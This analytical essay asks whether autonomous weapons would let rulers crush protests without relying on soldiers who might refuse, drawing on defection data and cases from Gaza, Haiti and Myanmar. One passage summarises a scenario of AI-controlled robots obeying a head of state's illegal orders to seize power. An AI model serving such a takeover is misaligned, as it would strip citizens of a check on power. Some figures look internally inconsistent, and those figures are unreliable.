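Advocacy websites often repeat that defections make a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed. The number comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's article *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They counted a campaign as successful if its stated goal was met within two years of its end and the campaign had clearly contributed. They defined defections as large-scale breakdowns in carrying out the regime's orders, not individual desertions.

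For the 94 nonviolent campaigns in their statistical model, they estimated a "relative risk ratio" of 46.51. This compares the number of successes for each failure with and without defections, holding other measured factors constant. Suppose that without defections one campaign succeeds for every one that fails. With defections, between 46 and 47 would succeed for every one that fails. The chance of success would nearly double, from 50 percent to about 98 percent. A probability can be multiplied by 46 only if it starts at about 2 percent or less. The article itself says "forty-six times more likely to succeed", which makes it easy to misread the ratio as a 46-fold increase in the chance of success.

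The estimate is probably imprecise as well. A ratio that large usually means that very few failed campaigns had defections, so reclassifying a handful of cases could change it a lot. When Stephan and Chenoweth looked at all campaigns that met a violent crackdown, both violent and nonviolent, the ratio was only 4.44. Defections occurred in only about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without a major breakdown in the security forces.

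Scholars more often cite a figure of 60 percent from the book that followed, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011). E-International Relations' *Review* of the book describes it as a 60 percent rise in the probability of success. That could mean the probability becomes 1.6 times as large or rises by 60 percentage points. The table compares both readings with the ratio from 2008, ignoring partial successes for simplicity.

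| Chance of success without defections | 1.6 times as large | 60 percentage points higher | Ratio of successes to failures multiplied by 46.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 70% | 84% |
| 30% | 48% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | Impossible | 98% |

A rise of 60 points is closer to what the 2008 ratio implies, but this is only weak evidence for that reading because the book expanded the original analysis.

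A 60 percent figure also appears in an essay published by the University of Dayton (2012), but there it is the total chance of success, not an increase. The essay's author had told an audience in September 2011 that Syria's uprising had a chance approaching 60 percent of removing Assad if it stayed nonviolent and the security forces kept defecting, and a 30 percent chance if it turned violent. The uprising did turn violent, so its outcome does not test the higher figure.

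Researchers now dispute the underlying data. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, argue that the book misreported some results and that its main finding, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, does not hold under modest changes to the statistical models. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables in April 2026. In August they responded with a working paper whose title, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about nonviolence, not defection, but the 60 percent figure is best checked against the corrected tables before it is quoted.

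### Does refusal cause the fall?

Soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is already certain to fall. If most defections happen for this reason, they are more a result of the ruler's collapse than a cause of it. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes, because it ignores the order of events. They counted any major defection up to the end of a campaign, so a brigade that changed sides a month before the ruler fled would count the same as one that changed sides the day he fled.

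Soldiers' defection and a ruler's fall can also have a common cause. Chenoweth (2020) argues in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that larger movements are more likely to win over soldiers, business owners, unions and professional associations. A ruler who loses all the civilian groups at once may fall even if the army stays loyal. In 1989 Moscow's refusal to support a crackdown weakened the East German leadership in several ways, only some of which involved soldiers.

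Rulers whose armies obey may also differ from other rulers in ways that help them survive. Ethnic stacking offers a rough check, because Croissant and colleagues recorded whether each ruler had chosen soldiers by ethnicity, religion, tribe or family. Combining this with their list of outcomes gives the number of rulers who left within a year:

| Type of army | Left after repression | Left after a loyalty shift or coup |
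|---|---|---|
| Stacked | 6 of 11 | 6 of 6 |
| Not stacked | 6 of 8 | 13 of 15 |

Rulers fell more often after defection in both rows, so stacking alone does not explain the pattern. But where the army was not stacked, obedience made little difference, with 75 percent of rulers falling after repression and 87 percent after defection. One possible reason is that reluctant soldiers may not obey for long. Venezuela and Mali, where soldiers turned on the ruler after a crackdown, are both in this group. However, the numbers are too small to rely on heavily, since moving one or two cases would change the result.

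How researchers choose their cases also affects the results. An endgame begins only when the police have failed, so the 78 percent of rulers who fell were already in serious trouble, and their record is a poor guide to what happens when an ordinary protest begins. Stephan and Chenoweth have a related problem, because they could not include nonviolent campaigns that the authorities crushed early.

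Loyal forces may also prevent uprisings from starting. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that people are less likely to mount a major nonviolent uprising when the ruler personally controls the security forces, because they expect those forces to shoot. The forty endgames do not include rulers whose troops deter people from protesting at all. The dataset therefore probably understates how much loyal forces help a ruler, even if it overstates how much a refusal harms one once an endgame has begun.

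The order of events in individual cases is better evidence of cause than these totals. Force had already failed to end Bangladesh's protests before the march on Dhaka in 2024, yet Sheikh Hasina fled only on the day the army let the marchers through. The size of the crowd may have made her fall likely anyway, but the army's refusal very probably determined when she fell. Much the same is true of Romania in 1989, where Ceaușescu left within hours of his troops returning to barracks.

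The effects of repression also suggest that armies influence the outcome of an uprising rather than only follow events. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, report that widespread defection ends a nonviolent campaign relatively quickly, but that brutal repression can too. China's leaders in 1989 and Bahrain's king in 2011 stayed in power after their soldiers cleared the streets. Refusal seems to bring down many rulers who were already weak, some of whom might otherwise have stayed in power.

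### Uprisings since 2014

In Sudan, months of protest led to a sit-in outside the army's headquarters in April 2019, and within days the generals removed President Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for thirty years. The army was not the only support he lost, since unions and professional associations had also stopped cooperating with the government. Grewal explains in *Why Sudan Succeeded Where Algeria Failed* that Sudan's protesters then secured a pact with what remained of the regime and began a transition to democracy, which Algeria's protesters could not do. Grewal attributes the difference to how well the protesters were organised, how united the security forces were, and how active foreign mediators were.

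Sudan's success did not last. The generals ended the transition with another coup in October 2021. In April 2023 the army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force that had also turned against Bashir.

Ashley, writing in the Journal of Peace Research, finds a similar pattern in nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013. After security forces defected, coups and civil wars were more likely and the new governments were less democratic. Ashley argues that defectors have the weapons, and often the motive, to threaten the government they helped bring in.

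The two studies make different comparisons, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the forty endgames, where most loyalty shifts led to democracy. Ashley compares revolutions with and without defections, while Croissant and colleagues compare loyalty shifts with repression and coups, after which protesters often got no democracy. An army's refusal could therefore make a revolution more likely to succeed and still leave the new democracy with dangerous generals. Croissant and colleagues note that militaries kept or gained significant privileges in half of the fourteen countries with loyalty shifts.

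In Madagascar in 2025, the army unit CAPSAT joined the protesters, and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The refusal became a coup when the unit's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, became president within days. The same unit had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009.

Nepal's prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned in September 2025, a day after police killed 19 protesters. The army then took control of the streets. But Nepal was a democracy, so the case would not count as an endgame.

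Repression kept other governments in place. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and shot people who protested against the coup. Much of the opposition took up arms and many soldiers deserted, but no large unit changed sides, and the generals remained in power. In January 2026 Iran's security forces killed thousands of people during protests, and the government survived.

These recent cases fit the older pattern. Bashir, Hasina and Rajoelina fell within days of losing the army's protection, while the governments of Myanmar and Iran had forces willing to kill and survived. But these are among the best-known uprisings of the period, so the list probably misses protests that the police ended before the army had to choose a side.

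### Why nonviolent campaigns now fail more often

Chenoweth counts 325 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Of those that had ended, about 51 percent succeeded. The success rate stayed above 40 percent from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65 percent in the 1990s, but since 2010 it has been below 34 percent. Only 8 percent of violent campaigns succeeded in the same decade. Between 2010 and 2019, 96 nonviolent campaigns began, up from 60 in the decade before.

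These are still the latest rates from this dataset, so the success rate for the 2010s does not reflect Myanmar, Bangladesh or any other uprising of the 2020s. Chenoweth lists an update covering campaigns up to 2021 but gives no release date. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate dataset on disloyalty itself, which ends even earlier.

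Armies may have become less willing to step aside. Loyalty shifts occurred in 11 of the 21 endgames between 1974 and 1999 and in three of the 12 between 2000 and 2014. Repression rose from 38 to 50 percent of cases, and coups rose from 10 to 25 percent. But the later group is small, and two-thirds of its cases date from 2011 to 2014, mostly from the Arab uprisings.

Chenoweth accepts that governments may have learned to handle protest better, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence before they have broad support, but puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. They rely too heavily on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other mass noncooperation, Chenoweth argues, and they have become smaller. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 percent of a country's population in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010.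 Police are more likely to contain a smaller crowd by themselves, in which case the ruler doesn't have to rely on soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

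## How would weapons that need no soldiers remove this check?

A ruler whose police can contain a protest never has to find out whether soldiers would shoot. With autonomous weapons, rulers could avoid finding out even when facing much larger crowds, because using force would no longer depend on thousands of people agreeing to it. A ruler might need to replace only the few units most likely to refuse, since soldiers take their lead from one another and the rest could then stay obedient.

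The argument has five steps:

1. Putting down a mass protest by force takes many willing people.
2. Those people can refuse, and enough refusals will stop a ruler.
3. They refuse partly because they feel kinship with the crowd, partly because they fear what a later government or court might do to them, and partly because they see or expect others refusing.
4. An autonomous weapon feels no kinship, fears no trial and does not watch what other units do.
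5. A ruler with enough autonomous weapons can therefore use force that soldiers would have refused to use.

Different authors have defended different steps, starting with the claim about kinship.

### The early reports

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, was the first major report on autonomous weapons from a campaigning organisation. It is almost entirely about war, but its one paragraph on repression describes the weapons as "perfect tools of repression for autocrats". Human Rights Watch argues that even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would not identify with their victims and would have to follow orders, however inhumane.

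In a chapter on legal responsibility for war crimes, Human Rights Watch argues that the threat of punishment cannot influence a machine unless it understands that breaking the law leads to punishment. The argument also applies to repression. A Romanian court convicted General Stănculescu for his part in the Timișoara killings of 1989, and a commander who can imagine such a trial has a reason to hold back.

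However, fear of punishment also makes soldiers obey, because a court martial for refusing is usually a more immediate danger than a trial under some future government. Neither threat works on a machine, but the ruler does not need to threaten it because it cannot refuse orders.

People would still have to send the machines out, and those people could still face trial. In *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), Human Rights Watch doubts that courts would hold commanders or programmers responsible for most of what an autonomous weapon does, but makes an exception for anyone who clearly meant to commit a crime with it. That exception would cover a ruler who orders a massacre by machine and the officers who carry out the order. Fewer people would therefore fear a trial. The officers could not hide among thousands of others who fired, but the ruler could choose them for their loyalty.

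In April 2013, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, warned that states could use autonomous weapons at home to suppress their opponents, terrorise the population and break up demonstrations. He also repeated an observation from Armin Krishnan's book *Killer Robots* (2009), that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. This gives a ruler a second reason to want them, since the soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd might also overthrow the ruler.

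Heyns asked governments to stop developing the weapons while discussing them. Governments first discussed the subject in an international forum on 30 May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

*Shaking the Foundations* then moved the argument from war to policing. Human Rights Watch pointed out that police could use the same weapons for riot control, and that an autocrat could use them to suppress protesters with a level of violence that human forces might rebel against. Neither of Human Rights Watch's two early passages on autocrats gives an example of an army that rebelled in this way. The best example from 1989 is Ceaușescu's army in Bucharest.

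### No share of the spoils

In a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, connected the argument to a theory of how rulers survive. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, who developed the theory, argue that leaders stay in office by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support they cannot do without. In an autocracy this coalition includes the people who carry out the repression, and the ruler has to keep them satisfied with pay, status and a share of the spoils. A ruler would not have to reward autonomous weapons. Roff adds that if the weapons were linked to systems that recognise faces and track people's movements and online activity, a ruler could also frighten members of the coalition into line instead of rewarding them.

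Machines could make loyalty cheaper to buy even if they replaced only some of the soldiers. Suppose a ruler spends $100 million a year on keeping 50,000 soldiers loyal, or $2,000 each. If machines costing $50 million a year replace 45,000 of them, the ruler can give the remaining 5,000 soldiers $10,000 each without spending more. But those 5,000 would know how much the ruler depended on them and might ask for more.

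Roff answers two objections. The first is that rulers will always need large bureaucracies, whose staff also want rewards. She accepts this, but replies that every system of repression so far has relied on people, so the past is a poor guide to one that does not. The second is that terror rarely works for long. She concedes that people may rise up, but thinks a ruler with good enough technology and either plentiful natural resources or foreign aid might survive. Other rulers would then copy that ruler, and those who could not build the weapons would buy them, openly or on the black market. Roff's replies show that such a regime is possible, but not that it is likely.

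A reader's comment under Roff's post describes a version that needs less advanced technology. Riot-control robots might require human supervision, but there would be fewer operators than soldiers the robots replaced. The operators could work in a handful of buildings, and digital records would show what each had done. A few armed loyalists could then watch many unarmed operators.

The same reader points out that robots could rely more on nonlethal force, because no officer's safety would be at stake, and that this would give protesters fewer powerful symbols. This may matter as much as obedience, because killings by obedient soldiers can turn other powerful people against a ruler, as they did in Poland and Thailand. A ruler whose robots could clear a square without killing anyone would avoid both that backlash and the risk of soldiers refusing orders.

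### From autocracies to democracies

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), make the fullest case for the first two steps of the argument and extend it to democracies. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and this dependence spreads power through society. AI that could do all these jobs might be loyal to a single person. They describe people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history.

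This check can protect a crowd from an autocrat, and in a democracy it also protects the constitution from a president or general who wants to seize power. Davidson and colleagues write that mature democracies rarely experience coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An officer who expects nobody to join a coup has good reason not to start one. Davidson and colleagues come closer than the other authors to claiming that soldiers watch each other and machines do not. They do not state the part about machines, but it follows from their description of machines that take orders from one person.

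A democracy could lose this protection without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tensions rise with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. Unlike Roff's autocrat, who buys the weapons to repress people, this government buys them for defence, and a leader misuses them only later.

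Davidson and colleagues also expect AI workers to weaken strikes, which Chenoweth thinks protest movements should use more. They add that a new ruler could then replace the people who had helped with the coup. All this requires AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can do everything a soldier does, but much less capable machines could shoot at people in a public square.

One tentative proposal is for governments to forbid AI weapons from firing on their own citizens and leave any human insurrection to the human army. The purpose would be to preserve soldiers' ability to refuse orders. This rule might appeal to a democracy whose citizens worry about their next leader, but an autocrat would have little reason to adopt it.

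### How many soldiers would a ruler have to replace?

An army does not have to be fully automated to be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Partial automation can also change what the remaining soldiers do. In the earlier example, ten units with thresholds from 0 to 9 all refuse, one after another.

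Suppose the ruler replaces the three units most willing to refuse, those with thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, with machines that never refuse. The most willing of the remaining units will refuse only after three others have. It sees no refusals, so it obeys, and so do the other six. All seven would have refused before the change, and their soldiers still think the same of the ruler and the crowd, but none of these units will refuse first.

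Replacing only the first unit would also have stopped the chain, but a false report of a single refusal would then be enough to restart it. With three units replaced, restarting it would take a report of three refusals.

| What the ruler does | Thresholds of the remaining soldiers' units | Soldiers' units that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces no units | 0 to 9 | 10 of 10 |
| Replaces the three readiest to refuse | 3 to 9 | 0 of 7 |
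| Does the same, but soldiers hear a false report of three refusals | 3 to 9 | 7 of 7 |
| Replaces the three least ready to refuse | 0 to 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Replaces the three readiest in an army where most units are very reluctant | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 7 of 7 |

The ruler would not need to know which units to replace. If he chose three of the ten at random, fewer than two of the remaining seven would refuse on average, because a gap anywhere in the chain of refusals stops it from spreading further. But choosing at random works only because the thresholds are so evenly spread. In the last row, several units are ready to refuse without waiting for anyone, and replacing three of them makes no difference to the rest. An army as reluctant as Algeria's seemed to be in 2019 might be more like this second case.

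If all seven units did refuse, the ruler would still have three units of machines. They might be enough to clear a square, but he could then face a war against most of his own army. Qaddafi's loyal brigades fought such a war in Libya after the eastern garrisons changed sides.

The presence of machines could also change the point at which soldiers defect. Soldiers might become more cautious if changing sides meant fighting the machines, much as foreign troops can deter a mutiny. Or they might refuse orders sooner after watching machines kill people in the street. Either way, shirking would harm the ruler less, because the machines could do the shooting while soldiers stood by.

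Rulers already use loyal guards, foreign troops and units stacked with their own ethnic group to reduce the risk that soldiers will refuse orders. Machines would help rulers most where those methods are hardest to use. A ruler in Tunisia or Egypt, for example, has no loyal minority large enough to fill an army, and soldiers there come from much the same population as the protesters.

Heyns expected autonomous weapons to start by doing particular tasks alongside soldiers instead of replacing them entirely. In the ten-unit example, that could be enough to remove the check if the weapons took over the tasks soldiers were most likely to refuse.

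### Protests that never start

International standards allow police to disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases, and never allow them to use firearms to disperse a peaceful one. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch doubts that an autonomous weapon could apply these rules. Peaceful protesters may push and shove, wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and someone defending himself against a counter-demonstrator can look like an attacker. Police officers can also talk to people and calm them down, which a weapon cannot do. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly.

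Most of these concerns are about mistakes, which matter mainly to a government that wants to obey the law. A ruler who wants a square cleared no matter how many people die does not care whether a weapon can distinguish a mock rifle from a real one.

The effect on people deciding whether to protest matters more to such a ruler. Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they seldom used it. Cebul and Grewal's research on conscription makes this plausible. If a reminder about conscripts made Algerians more willing to protest, a reminder that their army consisted largely of machines would presumably have made them less willing. The weapons might then work mainly by preventing protests, and nobody could count how many they had prevented.

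### The freedom to hold back

Shany and Shereshevsky's defence of a soldier's freedom to spare a lawful target does not depend on how often soldiers refuse orders. They cite George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he describes seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. The law allowed him to fire, and a machine that used all the force the law allows would have fired at that man and every other lawful target.

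Shany and Shereshevsky think the freedom not to pull the trigger is part of human dignity for both the soldier and the target. It lets the soldier remain someone who makes choices, and it lets the target hope that the soldier will have a change of mind. Any reason for holding fire would do, whether compassion or a whim. They build on Heyns and on the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argued that people must keep this freedom to keep their humanity in war.

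Shany and Shereshevsky's argument does not fit a crackdown perfectly. Orwell was free to shoot or not, but a soldier ordered to fire on peaceful protesters has a duty to refuse. Removing human choice in that case also removes a protection for people whom it is already illegal to kill. The argument adds more when a ruler is fighting armed rebels, whom soldiers may lawfully kill and are probably less reluctant to shoot.

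Shany and Shereshevsky accept two limits to their case. Machines that greatly reduced suffering in war might be worth the loss of choice. Designers might also build machines that imitate human restraint, although they see few signs that any government plans to.

### Do critics expect too much of soldiers?

Soldiers also kill without orders, as frightened troops did in Beijing in 1989 and in Romania during the panic after Ceaușescu fled. Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act out of fear or rage, and Heyns adds revenge, spite and prejudice. Heyns also notes that a robot can wait until someone shoots at it before firing, whereas a soldier may shoot first to stay alive. Machines might therefore have saved many lives during the panic in Bucharest, if somebody responsible had controlled them.

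The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes the strongest case against the campaigners in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that they compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his anger. As evidence about real soldiers, he cites statistics showing that about 90 percent shot at the enemy in combat in the Vietnam War, and a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He concludes that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

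Human Rights Watch replies that people can also respect the rights of others, and do so every day. That is true, but it does not show how often soldiers will disobey. A better reply is that Heller's figures do not show this either. The soldiers in Vietnam were facing armed enemies, not peaceful crowds, and the list of killings includes only massacres that took place, not those that soldiers refused to carry out. In the forty endgames that Croissant and colleagues studied, where the protests were mostly peaceful, 21 armies defected and 19 attacked the protesters. A few of the 21 probably never received an order to fire, but refusal was clearly not rare.

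Soldiers can also restrain a ruler without disobeying, by making their reluctance clear early. Military leaders seem to have done this in Chile in 2019 and the United States in 2020. Figures on how often soldiers obey orders leave out the orders that rulers decided not to give.

Heller also argues that designers could program machines never to attack anyone they identify as a civilian, even on a commander's orders. This could make them safer than soldiers under a government that wanted such a limit. But Heller insists that autonomous weapons do not really decide anything and only carry out targeting rules that people have given them. A ruler who intends to kill protesters would supply different rules. Heyns similarly writes that robots would not deliberately make civilians suffer "unless specifically programmed to do so".

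Heller's argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that machines would behave worse than soldiers in war, but a poor one to the argument about autocrats, because he compares how soldiers and machines would behave on average. A crowd facing a ruler who has decided to kill needs someone who can stop him, even if that person isn't good. Romania's soldiers had shot dozens of people in Timișoara and Bucharest before they stopped obeying Ceaușescu.

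However, obedient soldiers often failed to save their rulers, which limits how much difference machines could have made. In the forty endgames, 12 of the 19 rulers with obedient armies lost office within a year, compared with 19 of the 21 whose armies defected. If machines had given those 21 rulers the same chances as rulers with obedient armies, about 13 would have lost office instead of 19.

That estimate may be too low, because at least four of the 12 rulers fell after soldiers who had obeyed at first stopped obeying. Without those four cases, 8 of 15 rulers with obedient armies fell, and the same calculation gives about eight more survivors. Both estimates assume that the army's choice explains the whole difference between the two groups, and that machines would put down protests about as effectively as soldiers.

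On these figures, more than half of the 21 rulers would have fallen even with a force that never refused orders. Their own parties would probably have removed some of them, as Władysław Gomułka's did in Poland.

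## What can armed machines do against crowds today, and whom do they still depend on?

Governments already use remotely operated weapons to drop tear gas on crowds and to kill people from the air, but they still need police or soldiers to hold streets and make arrests. In the best-documented cases, a person also decides when to fire. A ruler with these machines therefore needs fewer people to cooperate, but still needs some.

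Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, call weapons completely beyond human control largely "a conceptual possibility". A weapon can be autonomous even if people activate it. Human Rights Watch notes that missile defences and some drones have had varying degrees of autonomy for years, with limits on what they target, where they operate and for how long. The machines that Israel and Haiti have used against people on the ground appear to be remotely operated.

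### Tear gas in Gaza and the West Bank

On 30 March 2018, an estimated 30,000 Palestinians demonstrated near the Gaza-Israel border, and Israel's Border Police dropped tear gas on them from drones. A police spokesman called it one of the technology's first operational deployments, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018). An Israeli spokesman said the drones release gas over areas the police want to keep protesters from reaching, according to Ynet News' *New drone technology drops tear gas on Gaza protesters*.

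Each drone has a camera and can release its gas capsules together or one at a time. *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights, reports that the drones gassed peaceful and violent protesters alike, and that a UN commission found one had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. The drones did not replace soldiers. Israeli forces also used live ammunition in 2018 and killed about 200 protesters. Demonstrations were still taking place at the border in September 2019. In January 2022 the police used the drones against Israeli citizens for the first time, at a protest by Palestinian Bedouin in the Negev.

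Later in 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled guns in the occupied West Bank. *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (McNeil, 2022) describes two turrets on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp and a similar system in Hebron. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier in the tower selects the target and the ammunition. Software tracks the target, and the gun fires only after algorithms have allowed for wind, distance and speed. VICE reported that the army told the newspaper Haaretz its trial in Hebron did not include live fire.

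The turret aims automatically, but a person still decides whether to fire, so a soldier who doesn't want to hurt anyone can decline to press the button. A reluctant soldier with a rifle can also aim over people's heads, which is harder to do with software that locks onto a chosen part of a person's body. An operator who wanted to miss would have to choose a harmless target, and a supervisor could see that choice on the screen.

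### Explosive drones in Haiti

Criminal gangs control most of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. In March 2025 a task force created by the prime minister began attacking them with small drones carrying explosives, with support from Vectus Global, a private American military company. According to Human Rights Watch's count, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026), the drones had killed at least 1,243 people in 141 operations by 21 January 2026, or about nine in each. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang.

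Reuters (2026) reported that the drone operators in Haiti track suspects on live video. More than half of the 17 children died in a September 2025 attack on a sports centre where a gang was handing out gifts. Officials in Berlin let the Leipzig march go ahead in 1989 after watching it on live television, whereas the operators in Haiti kept firing as they watched. But the operators were hunting gangs that had killed thousands of people, so their willingness to fire is weak evidence of what operators would do to a peaceful march.

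Haiti's police have taken few losses in these operations. According to UN figures in Small Wars Journal, the security forces' operations accounted for more than 69 percent of the 2,387 people killed or injured in Haiti's violence in the first three months of 2026. One police officer died in those operations and nine were injured. Some of the operations were ground raids, so drones only partly explain the low losses. If drones make fighting safer for the forces that use them, they could help a ruler who faces armed rebels, because fear of being killed is one reason soldiers desert.

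### A piloted attack in Myanmar

On the evening of 6 October 2025, about 100 people gathered in a village in central Myanmar for a Buddhist festival that was also a protest against the military government. A motorised paraglider dropped two bombs on them. At least 24 people died, according to BBC News' *At least 24 killed as paraglider drops bombs at Myanmar Buddhist festival* (2025), while an organiser quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Strike on festival protest in Myanmar kills at least 20, residents say* (2025) put the death toll at 40. Amnesty International's *Myanmar* describes the event as a peaceful candlelight vigil in an area where armed resistance groups operate. The participants were calling for the release of prisoners and opposing conscription and a planned election.

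A paraglider has a pilot, so this was not an attack by an armed machine. It is relevant because very few people had to agree to it. Many soldiers have deserted from Myanmar's army since the coup of 2021, but this attack required only a crew and the officers who sent it. Long before drones, aircraft let rulers kill protesters without the consent of large numbers of infantry. Syria's army, for example, used helicopter gunships in 2011. Armed drones also remove the danger to the pilot and cost far less than helicopters.

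### Clearing a street and keeping it

Killing people in a crowd is technically easier than controlling a city. A ruler under threat has to disperse people, stop them from coming back, arrest the organisers and protect government buildings.

| Task | What machines did in these cases | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Killing people at a gathering | Haitian drones carried and delivered explosives | Chose the targets and flew the drones |
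| Dispersing a crowd | Israeli drones and turrets delivered tear gas | Decided when to use it, and also confronted the crowds in person |
| Keeping people out of an area | Drones over Gaza gassed places the police wanted to close off | Patrolled the border |
| Holding a neighbourhood | Haitian drones supported police on the ground | Searched houses and stayed behind, or failed to |
| Arresting people | Nothing beyond helping to find them | Made the arrests |
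| Guarding a fixed point | Turrets covered a checkpoint in Hebron and a camp at Al-Aroub | Operated the turrets |

Haiti is the clearest example of how drones can kill people without giving the police control. Researchers at the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, quoted in Small Wars Journal, found that the drones kept gang leaders constantly moving and limited their daytime attacks. But by March 2026 the drones had killed no major gang leaders, and the police had arrested none. The leaders fortified buildings, dug shelters and surrounded themselves with civilians. In Bel-Air, a district of the capital, police had to go door to door with drone support.

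That campaign drove gangs out of Bel-Air, but Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), which carries a UN news report, says they gradually regained a foothold there and in La Saline, another district they had lost earlier in the year. The UN's envoy called for a stronger state presence in recently recaptured areas, which for now mostly requires people rather than machines. However, unarmed protesters would be easier to keep out of a square than armed gangs are to keep out of a slum. Repeated tear gas might be enough, at least while the supply lasted.

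Guarding buildings is probably the first task that machines could take over, because a turret does not have to move. In Tunisia in 2011, Ben Ali's soldiers mostly stood aside when protesters attacked the buildings they were guarding. Remote-controlled turrets would have let him rely on fewer guards, whom he could have chosen more carefully. According to McNeil, Israel has a robotic vehicle with cameras and machine guns that patrols its borders, so an armed machine can already cover more than one fixed point.

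Arrests are harder to automate, because somebody has to seize a struggling person without killing them and then take them to a cell. Machines can make arrests easier, though. Human Rights Watch reports that police widely use drones to record and profile protesters, including in France and Hong Kong. Officers can then arrest protesters one at a time at home, where there is no crowd to argue with the officers.

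### The people who remain

Israel's and Haiti's armed machines still depend on several kinds of workers, each of whom could refuse in a different way.

| Who | What they do | How they could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Watch the video and fire | Decline to fire, or claim to have lost the target |
| People who choose targets | Supply names, places and times | Hold back a name or give an old address |
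| Technicians | Charge, arm and repair the machines | Report working machines as broken |
| Programmers | Write and update the software | Resign, or build in limits |
| Suppliers | Sell machines, parts and ammunition | Stop deliveries |
| Commanders | Decide where to send the machines | Leave them in storage |

Fully autonomous weapons would not need operators and might need fewer people to choose targets. The other jobs would remain, though some need only a few people. The technicians' work can also be dangerous. Reuters reported that in August 2025 an explosive drone went off by accident at a Haitian police base and killed two officers.

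These workers differ in when they can refuse and in how much they know. A soldier in a square can see the crowd and knows what the order means, while a programmer does the work months or years earlier and may believe that the weapon is for defending a border. Engineers at DJI, a Chinese drone manufacturer, had even less chance to object to the use of their products at the Gaza protests, because nobody had yet planned that use when they did their work. According to Bellingcat's *First ISIS, then Iraq, now Israel* (2018), Israel appears to have bought hundreds of DJI's commercial drones in 2017, and its army used commercial drones widely around Gaza the following spring.

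Some of these refusals would do a ruler more damage than a soldier's. A programmer who withholds an update, or a supplier who stops sending batteries, could eventually disable every machine of that type. But such refusals take time to have an effect, and a ruler who already has charged drones and a week's ammunition can clear a square before then. Most of the people who could stop the attack on the day are operators, technicians and commanders.

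Secrecy makes it harder for the people who choose targets to refuse, and harder for others to support them if they do. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that outsiders have received no information about the mandate or composition of Haiti's task force. Protesters can try to win over soldiers they see in the street, for example by bringing them food, but they can't do this with an analyst whose name and office they don't know.

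None of these governments seems to have adopted the machines because its own forces had refused orders. Israel's army wanted to keep its soldiers away from stones and firebombs, and Haiti's government was losing its capital to gangs. The cases are therefore evidence of what the machines can do, but not of whether a ruler can replace unwilling soldiers with them.

### Would remote operators refuse?

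A ruler would gain little from machines that still need remote operators if those operators were as likely as soldiers to refuse orders. A reader commenting on Roff's 2016 Duck of Minerva post argues that operators would be easier to control than soldiers, because they could be few, recorded and guarded by a handful of armed loyalists. The reader adds that operators would be less willing than soldiers to sacrifice themselves in combat, which would presumably make them less likely to fight their guards.

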